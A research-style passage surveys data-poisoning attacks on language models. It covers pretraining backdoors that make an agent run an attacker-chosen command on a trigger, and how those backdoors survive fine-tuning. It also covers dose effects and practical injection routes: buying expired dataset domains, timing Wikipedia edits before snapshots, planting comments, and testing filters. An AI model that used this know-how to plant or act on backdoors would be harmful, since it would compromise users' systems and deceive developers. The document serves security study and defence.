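In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through a longer training process. The backdoor makes an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its output, in this case by running commands on the user's computer.

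Hu and colleagues pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for completing tasks correctly.

The study compared two types of trigger. A rare string doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. An ordinary string appears naturally in the requests of the people the attacker wants to harm. A backdoor attacker usually must also control an input when the model is used, but one who uses an ordinary string has nothing left to do once the model is deployed.

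Each model made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. The range covers those three runs after GRPO, and the last column gives the percentage of individual attempts that contained the command.

| Trigger | Weights | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO | Range | Single attempt |
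|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.0–3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.3–9.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |

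The most prominent result, 92.7%, comes from giving the attacker 32 chances per prompt. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times. That makes sense for an attacker who will accept any victim. For one particular request, 50.9% is the better estimate, and it is still alarming.

The backdoor's success rate is low after pre-training because the model hasn't learned the chat format of the test prompts. The model learns this format during clean fine-tuning, and the backdoor then becomes visible. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model could easily miss it. DPO had almost no effect on the backdoor, and GRPO reduced it slightly in some models.

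The controls strongly suggest that the poison caused this behavior. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of attempts when the same kind of prompt lacked the trigger. The poison did not noticeably change general ability. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

All the figures in the table come from the more effective of two styles of poison text. With the other style, which imitates recorded conversations, the 4B model's success rate after GRPO was 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0% for the rare one. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their poison as conversations. Their failure to make the harmful-request backdoor persist may therefore be partly due to that style, so it is weak evidence that such backdoors can't survive.

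### Count against rate

Souly and colleagues emphasise the number of poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues mostly report rates, so their smallest doses look further apart than they are. The lowest rate at which Hu and colleagues saw the backdoor survive was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, split into 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained nearly as much text, at 420,000 tokens.

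Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs covering both triggers and all three model sizes, and the attack failed every time. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because their 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as much text as the earlier 250, and the behaviour had to survive three stages of post-training. Together, the two studies can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens.

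These are their reduced-dose runs with the rare string, each a single training run:

| Weights | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Prompts with a success after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
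| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The 1.4% result means the agent issued the command at least once on about 14 of 1,000 prompts. In single attempts the figure was 0.07%. The same 4B model did worse with twenty times as much poison, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise between runs. Some of their models with 0.1% poison issued the command without the trigger on up to 1% of prompts, so 1.4% isn't far above the background rate, but the low-dose models never issued it without the trigger. Poisoning at 0.0005% probably had some effect, but one run can't show how strong it was.

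The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest here to testing whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. Success was neither similar in all three runs, as it should be if only the number mattered, nor steadily lower as the corpus grew, as it should be if only the share mattered. The 1.7B model's 20.8% was also higher than the result for any of the three 1.7B models in the main experiment, which had trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance differences between runs are evidently large enough to hide the effect of the amount of poisoned text.

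The evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data for a simple backdoor measured before post-training. There are too few low-dose runs to tell whether this also holds for a backdoor that has to survive a full training process.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data matters more for behaviours that need more poison. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. The gibberish backdoor would need 250 documents if the count stays constant, or about 9,600 if the 13B model's rate does. A determined attacker might manage either. A behaviour that does need 0.1% of the training data would take 10 billion tokens, and at that scale the difference between a count and a rate could determine whether the attack is possible.

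### Do larger models keep more of the poison or less?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They mostly studied how poison gets from public comment sections into a corpus, but they also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on poison that had no trigger and favoured one company over a competitor.

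A model's score is how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to this score, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. Supervised fine-tuning was the only post-training.

| Weights | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
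|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

At the two lower poison rates tested, 0.01% and 0.001%, the 1.3B model kept about a fifth of the effect and the 65M model kept more than half. The downward trend is therefore not limited to the highest rate, although the differences left after fine-tuning are small and are based on 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies.

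The scores before fine-tuning also suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text at that stage. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per weight, so the 709M model was trained on eleven times as much text as the 65M model. At a rate of 0.01%, the smaller model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and its score rose by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the larger model was trained on about 280,000 and its score rose by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points, respectively. In both comparisons, the smaller model's poisoning rate was ten times the larger model's, but the increases were nearly the same. One reservation is that the models also differ in size.

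The two sets of results on persistence probably don't conflict, since the groups planted different kinds of behaviour. A preference without a trigger shows up in ordinary conversation, which is what fine-tuning changes. Clean fine-tuning examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to change the triggered behaviour directly. If larger models learn more from the same fine-tuning data, they could lose the preference faster and still keep the backdoor. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it.

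The experiments also differed in other ways that could affect the trend:

- Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same 100 billion tokens. Their smallest model therefore had about 167 tokens per weight and their largest 25, so the effect of size is mixed up with the effect of longer training.
- Graf and colleagues kept the number of tokens per weight constant, which gave their larger models more poison at any given rate.
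- Graf and colleagues could calculate what share of an effect survived. Hu and colleagues couldn't do this meaningfully, because their test hardly detected the backdoor before fine-tuning.

Other work gives some support to each half of this explanation. Souly and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, though those backdoors were inserted by fine-tuning, not during pre-training. Zhang and colleagues could still measure the untriggered preferences they had implanted in a 7B model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Graf and colleagues' downward trend therefore doesn't justify assuming that untriggered poison disappears in models larger than theirs.

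### Damage to the model as a whole

Some poisoners may only want to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage by training poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. They then compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text. The relative increase, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

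$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how much filtering reduces the damage. If a filter removes 90% of the poison, the damage falls to a hundredth of what it was when $a$ is 2, to a tenth when $a$ is 1, and only to about a third when $a$ is 0.5.

Simple reasoning predicts an exponent of 2. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$, a clean loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a loss on poisoned data of $(\theta-1)^2/2$. Training on the mixture minimises

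$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2},$$

which puts the weight at $\theta = \varepsilon$ and raises the clean loss by $\varepsilon^2/2$. Halder and colleagues prove that the same generally holds for larger models, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean loss has a well-defined minimum. The poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage grows with the square of that movement.

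The exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simpler model that they could solve exactly. In it, a few clean examples carry a very strong signal, and the chance that an example's strength exceeds $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. The learner caps extreme values. A higher cap preserves more of the clean signal but also lets each poisoned example do more damage. With the best possible cap, the exponent is

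$$a = \frac{q}{q+2} \quad \text{or} \quad a = 2 - \frac{2}{q},$$

depending on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn. The first formula applies when there are only a few clean examples per feature, so that a single poisoned one can dominate. The second applies when clean examples are plentiful and dilute the poison everywhere. For $q = 2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so filtering out most of the poison would help much less in the data-poor case.

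Applying this model to real language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work. They also used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies, and they say that the behaviour at small rates needs further experiments, so using their power law to predict the effect of 250 documents would be a mistake. Still, in their theory overall damage depends on the poison rate, which suggests that adding clean data helps against a poisoner who wants to degrade the whole model, even if it does little against one who wants a backdoor.

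### What the attacker did not need to know

Most of the image attacks that relied on a surrogate became much weaker when the surrogate differed from the victim's network. The attackers in these language-model experiments had no surrogate and knew very little about the victim. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know the architecture or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and couldn't control post-training or when the poison would appear in training. A chat template is the format that separates a user's messages from the model's. They wrote their poisoned conversations in the templates of five public models, and none of these templates matched the victim's.

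Hu and colleagues' attacker also did not know the clean data mixture, the training settings or the software around the agent. Keeping these secret would not have helped stop either attack. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, knowing the size of the corpus is also of little use to a poisoner.

Some attacks on language models do require access to a model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used gradients to craft poison that teaches a model a behaviour absent from the training data. An attacker needs some model to compute those gradients, so public weights could help. The advantage for the attacker is that a filter that searches the corpus for the harmful behaviour itself will find nothing to remove.

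In their experiments, Zhang, Souly and Hu and their colleagues put the poisoned text directly into the corpus. A real attacker first has to get it through the developer's collection and filtering, and knowing the data sources helps with that.

### Frontier scale

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Souly and colleagues tested it only before post-training. The largest to go through supervised fine-tuning and DPO had 7 billion weights, and the largest to go through reinforcement learning had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger and expect them to be at least as vulnerable. They base this expectation on a trend across three model sizes, but the results of individual runs overlap between the two smaller sizes. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier with scale because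 a larger corpus offers more places to plant the same number of poisoned documents. Their argument assumes that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant well beyond 260 billion tokens, which is plausible but untested.

Frontier training also includes steps that these experiments left out. Hu and colleagues point to mid-training, a phase after pre-training in which developers give high-quality data more weight. Mid-training might remove a backdoor, as continued training on clean data partly did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or strengthen it if poisoned documents pass as high-quality text.

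The planted behaviours were also simple. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command each give the model one response to learn. Hu and colleagues didn't attempt a case they consider particularly worrying, a coding agent that inserts a different subtle vulnerability into each program it edits. A model might need many more examples to learn a behaviour that has to adapt to its context, so 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough.

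## What published data sources, collection dates and filters give a poisoner

Published information is more useful for some ways of poisoning a developer's next training set than for others. Some attacks require an exact address or hour, while others require almost no information about the developer.

### Buying addresses on a published list

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. Maintainers do this because storing the images is expensive and because privacy or copyright may prevent them from distributing copies. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images.

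In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues exploited the fact that a dataset's list of image addresses stays fixed while the images at those addresses can change. When a domain name's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. They call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer saw one set of images and later users download another. The buyer doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, since every download after the replacement includes the new images.

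In 2023, $60 was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table shows what a larger budget could buy for five of the datasets studied. The last two columns are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
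| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new list isn't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Some of its domains had expired during collection, which took nearly a year.

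The download figures come from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images that the dataset listed on those domains. They returned an error message instead of images, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can read them and buy domains whose images already have useful captions. With a budget of $1,000 for domains, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model similar to CLIP. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and made a safety filter flag a harmless image as sexual content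 more than 90% of the time.

The published list provides nearly everything needed for this attack, but Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried it out. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed both owner and images, and the only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Why publishing file hashes blocks this route

A maintainer could respond by hiding the list, but then nobody could use the dataset. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every image instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file that matches the first one's. If the maintainer computed the hash $h$ from the original image, a user who downloads the file $x'$ keeps it only if

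$$H(x') = h,$$

where $H$ is the hash function.

A published hash doesn't help an attacker replace an image, because only the original file will pass the check. It does let anyone who has a copy of a picture confirm that the identical file was in the dataset, but the list of addresses already reveals most of this.

Hash checks can reject harmless images, because website owners often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, so they would save many of these images. But attackers can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this kind of hash a real defence.

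A published hash also does nothing if nobody checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig, another set of celebrity faces, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, adopted hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added a checking option to the download tool responsible for about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no such hashes.

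### Editing just before a snapshot

Developers train on the snapshots that Wikipedia regularly publishes of all its articles, because Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape its live site. An attacker who vandalises an article at a random time will probably miss the snapshot, since editors often undo vandalism within minutes. If the attacker knows when the snapshot program will copy that article, they can make the edit just beforehand, and the poisoned version stays in the snapshot even if editors soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

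Carlini and colleagues studied a program that copied Wikipedia articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the program's progress. They used earlier snapshots to predict when the program would reach each article. Most predictions were within half an hour of their best later estimate of that time, which was itself uncertain by about another half hour. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour.

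A malicious Wikipedia edit will miss the snapshot if it is made too late, and editors may undo it before the snapshot if it is made too early. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these risks, and tried to poison every English article once, would succeed with 6.5% of them. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they tested were easier to poison than English.

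Carlini and colleagues estimated these figures from public records. They made no edits, because they thought live tests would harm Wikipedia's editors. They concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this at scale, and that they chose the best timing with hindsight. But an attacker who cared about only a few articles could edit them repeatedly. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, but it supports the narrower claim that someone could get a modest number of chosen edits into a snapshot.

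Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences to Wikimedia, which had acknowledged the problem before they published. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this protects roughly

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles from a single badly timed edit. The second is to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make before releasing the snapshot. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

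Random ordering works by hiding the schedule from the attacker, but the waiting period works even if the attacker knows the exact schedule. A curator who uses the waiting period can therefore publish the schedule with much less risk.

### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus for training language models. Most of the corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues, whose experiments on implanted brand preferences appear above, asked whether an attacker could plant text in the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on ordinary websites. Their attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use.

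They estimated the chance that poison aimed at a random page would end up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Of about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues took archived copies of such pages and replaced real comments with poison. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction reports 0.15%.

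If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as they were for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the attacker has to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts end at once because the page has no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which isn't many for an automated program.

However, the estimate leaves out several obstacles:

- A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. An attacker who refused to create accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages.
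- Graf and colleagues didn't post on live sites, so they couldn't measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove.
- Planting comments in archived pages takes for granted that a crawler will return after the attacker has posted.

The threshold of 250 is a more serious problem, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If success depends on the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final corpus to match them. At the same inclusion rate, the attacker would have to try more than six million pages and post over 200,000 comments. The figure of 190,000 is therefore probably optimistic for the attacker.

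Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Only 1.2% of the gibberish poison survived the rewriting, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one company was better than another. When the poison combined a trigger with a harmful answer, the harmful content survived in 70% of cases and the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore protects well against strange strings but much less against ordinary false claims.

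Buying advertisements on thousands of sites doesn't get a poisoner's text into Common Crawl, even if the developer publishes every source and date. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because an advertisement normally loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but usually in a separate frame whose content the surrounding page can't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it automatic topic links or stray code.

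### What an attacker can test on public filters

The developers of several open corpora publish their filtering programs, so an attacker can test poison against them before planting it. Graf and colleagues simulated this for misinformation, defamation and comments meant to confuse a model about who made it. GPT-4.1 wrote a comment, ran it through the filters, and used the result to try to write a better one. Repeated attempts didn't make the comments significantly more likely to pass the filters.

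This probably happened because the filters judge whole pages. A page that is too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language fails even if it has a good comment. Pages with the original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poison. Public filters might still help an attacker choose which pages to comment on, but Graf and colleagues didn't measure how much this would help.

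An attacker who owns the whole page has more options. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools built to interfere with AI crawlers, including tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-written pages. The researchers rebuilt one tarpit's page format, filled it with meaningless text, and ran the pages through the filters behind FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. In the original format, 91.9% of the pages passed, but a single change to the punctuation reduced that to 16.4%.

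The developer's choice of filters also matters. One layout change raised the share of these pages that passed the filters of another public corpus, DCLM-baseline, from zero to 4.4%, but cut the share that passed FineWeb's from 91.9% to 0.3%. A page owner who knows which filters to expect can therefore gain a lot from testing, while one who has to guess may optimise for the wrong ones.

Keeping filters secret protects a developer less if the poison would pass them anyway. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that deliberately produces faulty training data. Human checkers found errors in 66.5% of a sample, but 93.6% of the code passed the public filters for the StarCoder2 code models, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, not whether the code works. Examples from three published poisoning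 attacks also passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals.

Checking content is harder to automate. Six language models given the same instructions as the human checkers agreed with them only poorly to moderately. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest the easier defence of removing user-submitted text before training or filtering it separately. A developer can announce this defence without weakening it much, since knowing about it doesn't help an attacker who can only post comments on the page.

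### Attempts outside the laboratory

Futurism describes Poison Fountain as an attempt to get crawlers to collect data that will sabotage AI models, and SC Media reports that its supporters call data poisoning a necessary "weapon" against unchecked AI. Website owners forward suspected AI crawlers to the service, which generates new text or code for each request, so a developer can't block the material with a list of known bad files.

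Common Crawl, a public archive, saved 14 different Poison Fountain documents between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own feed. The one independent site that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked wasn't in the archive. In the same six months, Common Crawl saved 495 documents from the developer's demonstration of Nepenthes, a tarpit meant mainly to waste crawlers' time.

Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training corpus, so the researchers also searched part of FineWeb. They found one Nepenthes page in more than 443 million documents. The corpus only includes crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain was released, so it couldn't contain that service's output.

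They didn't train a model on any of this material, and there is little reason to expect the documents they found to affect one. Poison Fountain's documents contain unrelated errors, so they could make a model worse overall but are unlikely to plant a backdoor. In Halder and colleagues' theory, overall damage depends on the poison's share of the data, and fourteen documents in an archive of billions of pages are negligible. Other crawlers may have collected much more, but AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store.

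The Pravda network consists of many websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages, apparently for few human readers. Some researchers therefore suspect that its operators want to influence language models, but they are inferring this from the network's behavior. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that popular chatbots often repeated false claims from the network and sometimes cited its pages.

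A citation shows that the page turned up in a search. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can quote an article that was never in their training data. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off the search and compare the model with one trained without these sites. Even if the model gave a false answer with search off, it could have learned the claim from the many other places where it appears.

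### What the law makes developers publish

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. According to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* also lists when the data was collected, any modifications to it, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law doesn't require developers to publish the full contents of the datasets.

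According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, with sample values. Legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary", according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, which says some developers may now claim that a single summary of all their datasets is enough. If they are right, a developer could list a few sources without linking them to particular datasets.

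xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. One of its arguments was that the summary would expose trade secrets. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, a federal district court refused to suspend the law in an order that Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) dates to 4 March 2026. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. As Mondaq points out, he decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and did not uphold the law as constitutional.

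xAI appealed. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026. Even if California wins, enforcement may be weak, because AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and the attorney general has to rely on a general law against unfair competition.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content from providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, is more specific than the California law. Providers name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they give the names of the crawlers, the months of collection and the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. Providers don't have to list individual pages.

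| Route | What the attacker needs | California summary | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Exact addresses that the developer will download again | May name a public dataset | Names large public datasets |
| Edits before a snapshot | The time of copying, to within about an hour | Period of collection | Months of collection |
| Comments | Pages that accept comments and pass the filters | Very little | Domains that supplied the most content |
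| The attacker's own pages | A visit from the crawler and a format that passes the filters | General account of data processing | Crawler names and a general account of processing |

The name of a public dataset is probably the most useful detail for an attacker. If a summary names LAION-400M, the attacker can get every image's address and caption from the dataset's maintainers. But the developer has already trained the model that the summary describes, so poisoning the images works only if the developer downloads them again, and checking their hashes would prevent this.

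The EU's list of domains could help someone decide where to comment, since a site that supplied a lot of text for one model may well supply some for the next. The list is less useful for buying expired domains, because the sites with the most content are mostly large ones whose owners are unlikely to let them lapse. It adds little about a developer who relies on Common Crawl, which already publishes an index of the pages it saves, but reveals more about one who crawls the web independently. Neither summary gives times precise enough for frontrunning or enough detail about the filters to test poison against them.

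Outside auditors also get only part of what they need, but the summaries are more useful to them. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) argues that source information helps outsiders assess the risk of poisoning and judge whether test questions have leaked into the training data. An auditor could check whether a developer used a dataset with no hashes, or search the EU list for expired domains and sites with open comment sections. Hattingh concedes that disclosing sources only to regulators might serve part of the public interest.

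A dataset's collection dates can rule out a source of poison, but they can't show that a particular page is in the dataset. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the Nepenthes page because FineWeb and Common Crawl both publish their contents, and the timestamps of the two copies matched to the second. An auditor with only the kind of summary California or the EU requires could have worked out that FineWeb was too old to contain Poison Fountain's output, but could not have found the Nepenthes page.

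## How training data is reconstructed from a classifier

The first model inversion attack targeted a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and it started an argument about what counts as a leak. An attacker who uses a model to infer something private may have learned about the people in the training data, or only about people in general. The argument matters less for face recognisers, because a class can correspond to one person.

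### Inferring a gene from a dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked how much a formula for warfarin doses reveals about a patient's genes. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Medical researchers therefore fit formulas that predict the dose from age, height, medical history and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often keep the patient records private but publish the formula in a journal.

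The attacker has to know the patient's true stable dose, which is a strong assumption, and some background such as age, race, height and weight. The basic calculation requires the model to predict exactly that dose. Real models are rarely exact, so the full version keeps every record that fits the known background and also weights it by how well it explains the dose:

$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{\mathbf{x}:\, \mathbf{x}_t = v} \pi\big(y, f(\mathbf{x})\big) \prod_{i} p_i(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

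The added factor $\pi$ is the probability that a patient's true dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(\mathbf{x})$, and the $p_i$ are again the population frequencies.

The attacker can get two of these inputs from ordinary scientific documentation. Medical papers commonly report the population frequencies, and for a linear model the attacker can estimate $\pi$ from the standard error, which often appears next to the formula. The attacker also has to run candidate records through the model, but doesn't need to look inside it.

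A small invented example shows what the calculation can achieve. Suppose 20% of people carry a variant, and a dose like this patient's occurs in 60% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. Then

$$P(\text{variant} \mid \text{dose}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.43.$$

The attacker's estimate has more than doubled, but their best guess is still that the patient lacks the variant. The dose would have to be more than four times as likely in carriers as in non-carriers to change that guess.

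The result for CYP2C9 was similar. The attack ranked patients slightly better than chance, but its guesses were no more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which is right for 75% of patients. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict CYP2C9 did no better, so the attack was probably limited by how much a linear model can capture about this gene.

VKORC1 has three genotypes of roughly equal frequency. Always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time. The attack was right 58% of the time, only about 5 percentage points below a predictor built for the task. The attack works because this gene strongly affects the dose. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, its variants explain about 27% of the differences in stable dose between patients.

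### Is this a leak of the training data?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to this kind of result in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". On this view, an attack that also works on patients outside the training data is inference about a population and should not be called a leak of the dataset.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, written in a dispute over the US census. Medical studies established that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer, even if the studies ended before he was born. They write that calling this a violation of his privacy is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

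Shmatikov (2016), in *Machine Learning and Privacy*, recommends McSherry's post and offers a way to measure the disagreement. He counts a breach only to the extent that an attacker can infer more about a member of the training set than about an arbitrary person from the same population.

By McSherry's standard, most of the warfarin result isn't a breach, but a small part is. For VKORC1, the attack was about 3 percentage points more accurate on the 2,644 training patients than on 853 patients whom Fredrikson and colleagues had held back (their introduction gives 4 points). So about 19 of the 22 points gained over guessing would apply equally to someone outside the training data, and the other 3 depend on being in it. A gap remained on average when the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with different splits.

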